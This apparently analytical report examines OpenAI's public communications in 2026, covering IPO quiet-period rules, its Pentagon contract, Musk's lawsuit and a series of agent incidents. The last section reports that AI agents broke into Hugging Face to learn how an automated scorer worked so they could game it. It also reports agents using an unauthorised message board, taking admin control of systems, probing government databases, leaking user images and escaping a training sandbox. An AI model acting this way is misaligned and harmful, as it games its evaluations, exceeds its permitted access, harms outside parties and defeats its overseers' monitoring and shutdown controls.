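2. In the last 30 days that protection no longer applies, and the company may not offer shares to the general public in any form. It can still release factual business information, publish a short notice that it plans to sell shares (Rule 135), and sound out large professional investors.
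3. After the public filing the company can make offers orally, but not in writing until it has a prospectus with a price range. Most electronic messages count as writing. A live webcast is oral, for instance, but the same webcast on demand is written.
4. Once the SEC declares the registration statement effective, the company can sell the shares. The quiet period lasts until 25 days after the offering.

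The 30-day period is counted back from the first public filing, as Ropes & Gray's *Communications During an IPO* also explains, so OpenAI's confidential filing in June did not start it. OpenAI made its June announcement under Rule 135. Altman could not rely on Rule 163A for his remarks in September, because he talked about the IPO. But he ruled out a sale that year, which was unlikely to increase demand for shares, and the SEC has not publicly objected. Gibson Dunn's stricter advice is that company representatives should not comment on an IPO at all.

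A company may continue its ordinary business, such as advertising its products, attending trade shows, answering factual questions and announcing factual developments, as long as it did these things before. A plain announcement that an AI system had caused harm would seem to qualify as ordinary business if OpenAI had regularly made such announcements, although lawyers for the company and its banks would normally read it first. Forecasts of revenue or growth would not qualify, nor would a new or much larger campaign for the corporate brand. The limit on brand campaigns affects Hazelbaker because her duties include the brand. If OpenAI goes public in 2027, she may have only months to establish which communications count as ordinary business.

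Gibson Dunn also recommends that one or two senior officers handle all contact with the media and investors, and that lawyers approve every interview in advance. That would be a large change for Altman. TBPN could be another problem, because the firm warns companies not to pay for media coverage during an IPO, and OpenAI owns the show.

If a company breaks the rules on public communications during an offering, the SEC can delay its IPO by imposing a "cooling off" period. The company may become liable for statements that nobody checked properly, and buyers may gain the right to return their shares for a refund. The SEC can also make the company disclose the possible violation in its prospectus, according to Securities Law Blog's *Corporate Communications During the Public Offering Process; Avoid Gun Jumping*.

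Google ran into several of these problems in 2004. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave an interview to Playboy in April, about a week before the company filed for its IPO. The magazine published it in August, just before the shares went on sale, so potential investors could read the founders' praise of Google outside the prospectus. Google could not take the interview back, so it reprinted the text as an appendix to its prospectus, which made the company answerable for its contents. It also warned that it might have to buy back shares from IPO buyers if a court found a violation. The sale went ahead on 19 August, and the share price rose, which left buyers little reason to want a refund.

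The SEC relaxed the rules the following year. An interview like Google's would now probably count as a "free writing prospectus", which the company must file with the SEC unless it has already filed the substance of what was said. The company would still be liable for any serious misstatement.

The rules can also make it harder for a company to defend itself. *Quiet Period in a Noisy World*, a law review article, describes how the quiet period limited Groupon's reply when the media criticised the online discount company's business model and accounting after it filed for its IPO. OpenAI, which has many more critics, could face the same problem.

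It may get more freedom to communicate before then. In May 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the communication rules a "spider web", according to Debevoise's *SEC Call to Modernize the IPO Process* (2026), and SEC staff were preparing recommendations for reform. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reported that Atkins argued companies communicate very differently now than when the SEC last overhauled the rules, more than 20 years ago.

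## The agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI agreed on Friday 27 February 2026 to supply AI models for the Pentagon's classified networks, four weeks after Hannah Wong left. Either Lindsey Held Bolton or Chris Lehane was leading communications, but Altman announced the agreement himself on X. By the following Monday, OpenAI had renegotiated part of the contract.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

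The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was already using Claude, an AI model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The department insisted on being free to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which can decide to strike a target without direct human oversight. It was particularly worried about personal data that the government can buy, such as phone location records, because the law on using it is unclear. That week Altman publicly supported Anthropic's position, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026).

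On the Friday, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. His administration also said it was labelling the company a "supply-chain risk", which threatened its business with military contractors. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that just after Trump's order, Altman told OpenAI's staff that an agreement with the department was taking shape. He announced it a few hours later.

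### What OpenAI said it had agreed

Altman wrote on X that the department agreed with OpenAI's principles on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that "we put them into our agreement". The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could take over the contract if the government had just dropped Anthropic for insisting on the same limits.

Jeremy Lewin, a senior official responsible for foreign assistance, wrote on X that OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted a "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. If Lewin was right, the companies disagreed about how much protection those terms gave.

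On 28 February OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines". Critics focused on the first two. The third, which Anthropic had not asked for, barred high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores for citizens.

| Subject | Red line | Contract wording published on 28 February | Wording added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
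| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information" | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with "commercially acquired" personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | No use to direct them | No independent control of them "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | None |

The red lines had no exceptions, but the contract's weapons clause applied only where some other rule required human control. The department writes some of those rules, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that it could change its own policies "whenever it wants". OpenAI maintained that the contract held the department to the laws and policies in force when they signed it. Bullock thought this was probably true of the surveillance laws, but he found nothing in the published text that held the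 department to its existing weapons policy.

The surveillance clause covered "private information", so it did not cover location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who works on keeping AI aligned with human intentions, accused the company on X of accepting the term "all lawful purposes" and adding "window dressing".

Altman answered questions on X on Saturday night. He admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". He also said that the government had not threatened OpenAI and that the company would not take part in mass surveillance even if it became legal, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026).

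Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, joined him. When asked about purchased data, she said, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets." She added that the contract still prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

### The revision

Altman then asked Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract. On Monday 2 March OpenAI published the new wording on surveillance, which covered purchased data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under the contract. OpenAI described the wording as already part of the contract, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had not formally signed it.

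Bullock called the change "a significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The new wording also prohibits only "intentional" surveillance, so it may not cover information about Americans that the department gathers while watching someone else.

An unnamed Pentagon official told Axios that the addition showed the argument "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the department had no objection to the wording, OpenAI could probably have obtained it on the Friday by asking. But the backlash had put the department on the defensive too, and it may have agreed to more on Monday than it would have three days earlier.

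Altman wrote in a note to employees, which he also posted on X, that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He said the company had been trying to calm the dispute, but that "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The next day he told a staff meeting that the company did not "get to make operational decisions" about how the Pentagon used its technology. Employees might approve of one military action and oppose another, but "you don't get to weigh in on that", he said, according to a source in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. On the Friday he had told them that the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do something it refused to do. The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI could decide which kinds of request its models would refuse but had no say over which operations they supported.

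In his first major interview after the Pentagon contract, Altman told the podcast host Laurie Segall that he had "miscalibrated" the public's mistrust and wished he had announced the deal differently. He stood by the decision to make it, Segall said in Katie Couric Media's *Inside Sam Altman’s Revealing New Interview*.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI gave two main reasons for taking the contract. It believed the US military needed good AI models because its adversaries were adopting them, and it wanted to ease the conflict between the government and AI companies. It had asked the department to offer every company the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic.

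Altman said that if the deal calmed the conflict, "we will look like geniuses", and that otherwise people would go on calling OpenAI "rushed and uncareful". The conflict continued. Anthropic went to court in March, and in September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The dispute might have gone worse without OpenAI's deal, and the fact that it continued does not show that OpenAI's stated motive was false.

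OpenAI's case for its safeguards is stronger, because they did not depend on the contract's wording alone:

- OpenAI would run the models in the cloud, and would not install them on devices such as drones.
- Classifiers, programs that check each request, would block those that seemed to cross a red line. OpenAI might also train the models to resist such requests.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearance would work with the department, and safety researchers would also be involved.
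- The company could end the contract if the government broke its terms.

Mulligan argued that usage policies "on their own, are not a guarantee of anything". She said Anthropic had relied on them because it had already supplied the military with models that had some safeguards reduced or removed. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thought Anthropic had expected too much of a contract, since the department would always have some freedom to interpret it.

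A classifier can block a request that a contract would only prohibit, but it has to recognise the request as surveillance, which may be difficult if an analyst asks about one purchased dataset at a time. OpenAI also argued that cloud-only use ruled out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need the model on board. That is less certain for a weapon that can stay connected to a remote server. Outsiders could not test any of these safeguards and had to rely on OpenAI's account of how well they worked.

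### The public and the staff

The clearest figures on the reaction come from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, US users uninstalled the ChatGPT app 295% more often than the day before, Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. One-star reviews rose by 775% the same day, and the app received more than 5,000 of them on Monday 2 March. Claude topped Apple's US app chart, and that Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

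The effect on use was much smaller. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but that left them only 2% below the previous week. Its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. Lee gave no total for the removals, and removing an app does not cancel a subscription, so the figures don't measure how many paying customers OpenAI lost.

A group called Quit GPT planned a demonstration outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *OpenAI revising Pentagon contract; CEO Altman admits 'sloppy' deal*. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, said on X that the deal had not been worth making. The post received almost half a million views, according to Nolan.

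Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had also signed an open letter urging the companies' leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands. TechCentral.ie presented the letter as criticism of the deal, but its wording suggests that it predates OpenAI's agreement. The letter shows that many employees sided with Anthropic and that OpenAI's management had reason to expect trouble.

Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, announced her resignation on 7 March. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the agreement made its red lines clear: "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". The red line on autonomous weapons was again more absolute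 in this statement than in the published contract.

### Haste and principle

Kalinowski thought OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its limits, but she did not object to military work as such. She wrote that AI had "an important role in national security" and called her complaint "a governance concern first and foremost", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns after deal with Pentagon*. More preparation might have satisfied her, and perhaps Bullock, since he welcomed the revised surveillance terms.

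No wording would have satisfied people who believe OpenAI should not supply the military at all, or Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School, who objected to OpenAI's decision to sign when Anthropic had refused. He told Nolan that AI companies should have "stood together against the Pentagon". Altman replied that elected governments should have more power than AI companies. That is a serious argument, but it also concerns the decision and not how OpenAI explained it.

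The haste came partly from the decision itself, because Altman wanted a quick agreement to stop the conflict from growing. A communications chief who asked for a few more days would have been arguing against his strategy. Altman wrote that the deal "looked" sloppy, but OpenAI changed the contract as well as the explanation, so at least some of the fault was in the terms.

OpenAI could have known about the gap in the contract on purchased data, because Anthropic's talks had reportedly broken down partly over the same issue. It corrected the gap quickly, within three days, but only after users and employees had protested. Speaking first also did little to help OpenAI. A person at Friday's staff meeting described the talks to Fortune, and Altman announced the agreement that evening but left critics to find the contract's weak points over the weekend.

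The government also limited what OpenAI could publish. The company said it could not release the whole contract because it covered a classified system, and Bullock said nobody could judge the safeguards properly without seeing it. Some employees and outside analysts suggested letting independent lawyers read the contract and report to concerned staff. That might have helped without making the full text public, if the department had allowed it.

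Criticising the department was also risky. An OpenAI official said at Friday's meeting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had upset the department's leaders, partly with his blog posts. In March a federal judge found that the department had probably punished Anthropic unlawfully for taking the dispute to the press. Altman nevertheless called the action against Anthropic "a very bad decision".

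### The relationship since March

In July OpenAI published a fuller set of rules, which it said also covered its existing work for the department. According to *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the company had held listening sessions with employees and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to guide the process and give his own judgement. This was much closer to the deliberation Kalinowski had wanted, though it came four months after she left.

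The rules prohibit mass domestic surveillance and any use of force without "appropriate human judgment". But OpenAI said this did not require a person to approve every action a system takes, or rule out helping to choose targets or taking part in offensive operations. OpenAI called the February red lines consistent with these principles. The July text gives a better idea of what the company is prepared to support, though it would probably surprise anyone who had taken "no autonomous weapons" literally.

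In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026), OpenAI promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products to public bodies that oversee governments' use of AI. The company said it should not oversee governments itself.

On 2 November, the day before it announced Hazelbaker's appointment, OpenAI said that Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army who had left the Pentagon two months earlier, would become its senior counsellor for national security modernisation. Driscoll will advise the company and its partners on using AI for national and cyber security, especially with US allies. In *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026), Gwanhoo Lee of American University described the appointment as part of OpenAI's effort to win more government business by hiring prominent officials,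 and thought it could raise concerns about conflicts of interest.

OpenAI already had Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board, and had worked with the defence company Anduril since 2024. Driscoll knows how the Army buys technology because he pushed for cheap drones and commercial software there. But he resigned after reported clashes with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over promotions and the scale of modernisation, so he may be more useful to OpenAI with allied governments than with the Pentagon's current leaders.

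## The court case brought by Elon Musk

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial on 27 April 2026, two months after the Pentagon agreement. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business and profiting from it. On 18 May a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether OpenAI's leaders had misled him. By then, Brockman's private journal entries from 2017 were public, including his worries about being honest with Musk.

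### Musk's complaint and OpenAI's answer

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit and gave it $38 million over several years. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary the following year, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In 2023 Musk founded xAI, a competitor.

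Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. His central claim was that it had breached a charitable trust, a legal duty to use a gift for the charitable purpose the donor intended. Fortune (2025) explained that the case would depend on whether Musk and his co-founders had made such a binding agreement when he paid to set up OpenAI. Musk said he had given the money on condition that OpenAI would remain a non-profit and would be open source, so that others could use its technology freely. His lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that the company had treated the non-profit as a "shell" after 2019 and had abandoned openness and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023.

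OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had donated without conditions and had himself supported a for-profit company. They said he was suing to hurt a competitor. They also argued that he had waited too long to sue and had done the same things he was complaining about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and award damages of up to $134 billion (Michigan Public reported up to $150 billion). In April he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's non-profit instead of to him. *Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles* (Ostrovsky, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had criticised the Pentagon contract, as saying that returning such a sum to the non-profit and reversing the conversion would have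 been "catastrophic" for OpenAI.

In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the conversion in advance. She found some of the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she sent claims of breach of trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment to trial, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). Michigan Public's account of the verdict mentions only the breach of trust, the profit from it, and Microsoft's alleged help, so the fraud claims were apparently no longer part of the case by then.

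### Brockman's journal

In an American lawsuit each side can make the other hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journal this way and quoted it in a court filing.

In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, emailed Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". On 6 November Brockman wrote in a note that he and fellow founder Ilya Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a social purpose. He added that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". The judge cited the email and the note when she allowed the fraud claims to go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

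OpenAI responded on 16 January, the day after that ruling, with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which printed much longer extracts from the journal and explained them. Musk had wanted Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the non-profit by staying for a certain time, signing a non-solicitation agreement and letting him have two extra seats on the board. They never accepted. OpenAI argued that Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might break, which is a reasonable reading of the note. But later in the same entry, Brockman wrote that they could instead tell Musk they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. That would have been true, but it would have left out that they preferred a for-profit company.

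Brockman also wrote a line that is harder to defend. He said that if they created a for-profit company, Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting one, "just without him". OpenAI maintained in its commentary that the founders' preference "was not a secret" and that "no one ever lied to Elon", but did not explain how that fitted with the word "correctly". Brockman may have been imagining a future quarrel rather than admitting to a past lie, but he evidently thought Musk would have a valid complaint.

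The longer extracts also damaged Musk's case. His filing said he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the notes of that call, he was discussing how to "transition from non-profit to something" philanthropic that would also be a company, while keeping the "moral high ground".

Musk's lawyers also quoted Brockman's remark that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him. Brockman testified that the founders had discussed removing Musk from the board. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that Brockman said he and Sutskever had decided against it because it felt wrong personally, although it seemed right for the mission. In that context, the remark seems more like a reason for leaving Musk on the board than a confession.

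Other entries in Brockman's journal were harder to explain. Six days after telling Musk that the founders wanted to raise money for the non-profit, Brockman wrote that "making money for us sounds great and all". The Verge's *His story will correctly be that we weren’t honest with him* concluded that the journal made him look unreliable.

Court documents released in November 2025 showed that in February 2023 Altman had asked Zilis whether he should praise Musk publicly on X, which he later did. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to support Musk's case. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff about how much he knew of agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising the company. The jury never ruled on this accusation.

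Musk's testimony also caused him trouble. Asked under oath whether xAI had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's, he replied, "Partly." A company spokesperson could have declined to answer the same question from a reporter.

### The verdict

The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May and reached a unanimous verdict by 10:23. They found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for bringing his claims. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it.

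The Decoder (2026) reported that in their verdict, the jurors answered only questions about the deadline. The legal scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves.

OpenAI's founders maintained that Musk had known about their plans all along, PBS News reported. The jury evidently believed that he had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued, which weakens his claim that the founders deceived him for years. But he could still have been misled before he noticed, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Brockman was honest with him in 2017.

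Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether he had filed one by early December. Shari Diamond of Northwestern University said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory juries are rare and that their verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. An appeal would therefore challenge the judge's decision more than the jury's verdict.

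### The argument outside court

During the trial, OpenAI's lawyers spoke for the company. William Savitt led its trial team and talked to reporters outside the courthouse, and Sarah Eddy gave part of the closing argument. Altman had called the suit an attempt to use the legal system to slow down a competitor. Altman, Brockman and three other founders signed a 2024 blog post about the suit, but the January 2026 post named only OpenAI as its author.

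OpenAI's public account has changed little since 2024. In its first long reply to the suit, a post that year, OpenAI wrote that both sides had recognised the need for a for-profit company and that Musk had wanted either full control or a merger with his car company, Tesla. OpenAI also published a timeline of the founders' emails. It repeated the argument in January 2026, citing the journal as further evidence.

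Both sides used hostile language throughout the case. OpenAI accused Musk of "harassment" in January, while Hannah Wong was still chief communications officer. On its website, OpenAI later attributed the lawsuits to "jealousy" and "regret for walking away". Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff adapted a line from *Macbeth* to accuse OpenAI's leaders of having "false faces" and "false hearts". After losing, Musk called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as "a fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

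Both sides claimed more than the court had decided. Savitt said the verdict confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury made no finding about Musk's motives. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!"

The website page, which is undated but was updated by OpenAI after the trial, goes further than Savitt did. It says the jury found against Musk "after carefully weighing all the evidence over a number of weeks". The jury heard evidence for three weeks, but it deliberated for less than two hours and ruled only on the deadline. The page also says the court has "affirmed" the verdict. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict, but lawyers normally use "affirmed" when a higher court upholds a decision, so readers could easily think Musk had already lost an appeal.

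### What a communications chief could have done

OpenAI could win in court by showing that Musk had sued too late, even if everything he said about its leaders was true. But that defence alone could work badly with customers and the public, because it would not deny his claims. OpenAI's January post did not mention the deadline and concentrated on showing that Musk had wanted a for-profit company too.

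Nobody at OpenAI could rewrite the journal or withhold it for being embarrassing. Lawyers chose the arguments and questions, while the judge decided which subjects the court would hear. She ruled that AI's danger to human survival was outside the trial's scope, although concern about powerful AI was one of the founders' reasons for creating OpenAI. Witnesses had to answer under oath, and opponents could challenge a misstatement immediately. On the eleventh day, Savitt and Molo argued about whether Molo needed to correct a misstatement of his own, and Molo said it was ironic to discuss that instead of Altman's alleged lying.

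Musk brought the suit, and his lawyers chose which lines of the journal to quote. OpenAI replied quickly in January and published more of the text, although it still left some passages out. It does not seem to have corrected its account in any important way. Most of what it published was old documents that Musk's lawyers could check, so it had good reason to be accurate about their wording, if not always about their meaning.

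The dispute was about OpenAI's decision to become a business and what its founders had told Musk about their intentions. The founders made that decision and spoke to Musk years before Wong joined in 2021, so neither she nor a successor could have changed either. A better explanation also would not have satisfied people who think a charity should never become a business.

A communications chief would have had more influence over what OpenAI published outside court. She might have suggested admitting in January that Brockman had been uneasy about how he was treating Musk, since readers could see it for themselves. The lawyers would probably have objected, because Musk's team could have used the admission at the trial three months later. They would have had much less reason to oppose a plain account of the verdict on OpenAI's website, since the company had won because of the missed deadline.

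## The break-in at Hugging Face and the incidents after it

Two months after the verdict in the Musk case, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. This time OpenAI held most of the evidence, so outsiders depended largely on what it chose to publish.

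### The first week

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and was the first to disclose it, on 16 July, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. It told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. These details come from OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

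The company therefore disclosed the incident quickly, a day after it made the connection. Most of the delay came earlier, in the week it took to notice what its agents had done, and its communications team could not have announced the incident before then.

The table below counts the time from the end of each event, which for the break-in was 13 July.

| Date (2026) | Who spoke | What they disclosed | Time since the event | What later accounts added or corrected |
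|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | A break-in by an AI agent | 3 days | The agents were OpenAI's |
| 20 July | OpenAI, privately to Hugging Face | Its agents were probably involved | 7 days | An alert on 19 July had started OpenAI's investigation |
| No public date | Unknown | Notice to the authorities | Unknown | California's attorney general said his office was involved "since the start" |
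| 21 July | OpenAI | Its responsibility for the break-in | 8 days | Missed warnings since May; a different main motive for the attack |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR, an independent evaluator | Detailed reports | About 6 weeks | More incidents from May and June |
| By 26 September | OpenAI | A second escape, on 20 September, and a second pause in training | Up to 6 days | No known correction |
| By 16 October | OpenAI | Four more incidents, all in June | 3½ to 4½ months | OpenAI had found three of them only in August or September |
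| 16 November | California | A lawsuit over the break-in | 4 months | OpenAI disputes the state's account |

The quotation about the authorities comes from Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a POLITICO report. The quotation suggests that California learned of the break-in early, but Attorney General Rob Bonta may have heard about it from OpenAI, Hugging Face or the news.

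### What OpenAI added and corrected

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models had driven the attack, which it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". The headline, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", was gentler, and the post ended with friendly words from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue. Someone who read only the headline and the ending might have thought OpenAI was helping with an incident it hadn't caused.

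The statement said nothing about earlier warnings. OpenAI disclosed these in its August report:

- In late May an internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June an alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the message board. The on-call responders advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI shut the system down, fixed the weaknesses it knew of, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

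It is unclear how much the people who wrote the July statement knew about this. According to OpenAI, even the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. But some employees had known for weeks, so part of the problem was that the information did not reach those leaders. A communications chief would have depended on the same internal channels for information.

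OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals it missed "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". Only the second wording admits a mistake. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quoted the technical report's wording.

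Other corrections came sooner. On 21 July OpenAI had called the more capable of the two models "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon be able to use it. A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also said it had found "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials, and nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. By late September OpenAI had disclosed dozens of incidents involving third parties, according to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI may still be right that nothing else was as serious, since none of the later cases is known to have involved the takeover of a whole platform. But "a small number" gave the wrong impression, although OpenAI did say its review was continuing.

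OpenAI made these July additions at least partly in response to outside pressure. Hugging Face was about to publish its own 23-page account, and Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to say more. On 5 August OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference about the message board and said that the activity leading to the attack had begun in May. OpenAI published its full report three weeks later. Forlini noted that it was less technical than Hugging Face's and left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

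### METR's investigation

OpenAI also let three outsiders examine the evidence: two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had found in the data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report.

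METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected OpenAI's statement in July that "all evidence" suggested the agents were trying to find solutions to the test. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

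OpenAI limited METR's investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI had investigated the affair. METR could therefore check what the agents did in those weeks, but not when OpenAI's managers learned of it or whether they should have spoken sooner.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's text, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It relied heavily on AI tools to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts.

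METR also acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and wrote that this concern had affected "judgment calls" in drafting and editing. It stood by its findings and praised OpenAI for being forthcoming. Its correction on the agents' motive suggests that it could disagree with OpenAI, but an investigator that depends on companies' invitations is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to the records. Around the end of July, weeks before its report came out, METR had urged AI companies to log such incidents routinely and open the most serious ones to independent investigation, according to The Decoder.

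### The incidents of September and October

Within weeks, on 16 September, OpenAI described six new incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Kobie (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, that the company was planning a framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that goes against the instructions or intentions of the people in charge.

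On 24 September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to get into four government and university data systems in May and June. OpenAI had not made the attempts public, but it confirmed the report. The agents had been doing ordinary research, not security tests. In one case they reached non-public files of Australia's Medicare statistics service, though the authorities had no evidence that the agents had obtained patient records. Australia criticised OpenAI for taking about three months to notify it, according to *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026), a summary of the Times report. It is unclear how much of that time passed before OpenAI itself discovered the intrusion.

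OpenAI disclosed the next day that its agents had posted more than 50 images from ChatGPT users online. In August it had said that the Hugging Face incident did not affect customer data. That was a different event, so the August statement may still have been accurate, but customers who had found it reassuring now had reason to read OpenAI's assurances more narrowly.

In a second escape, an AI model in training got out of its sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate it from the outside world. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dated the escape to 20 September. On 26 September, Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped training again because the security improvements it made after the July attack had proved insufficient.

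This time OpenAI noticed quickly and went public within six days. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the escape in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. In August, a month earlier, OpenAI had published a post clearly explaining a stricter standard, under which staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. If the September alert counted as severe, OpenAI missed that target by about two hours.

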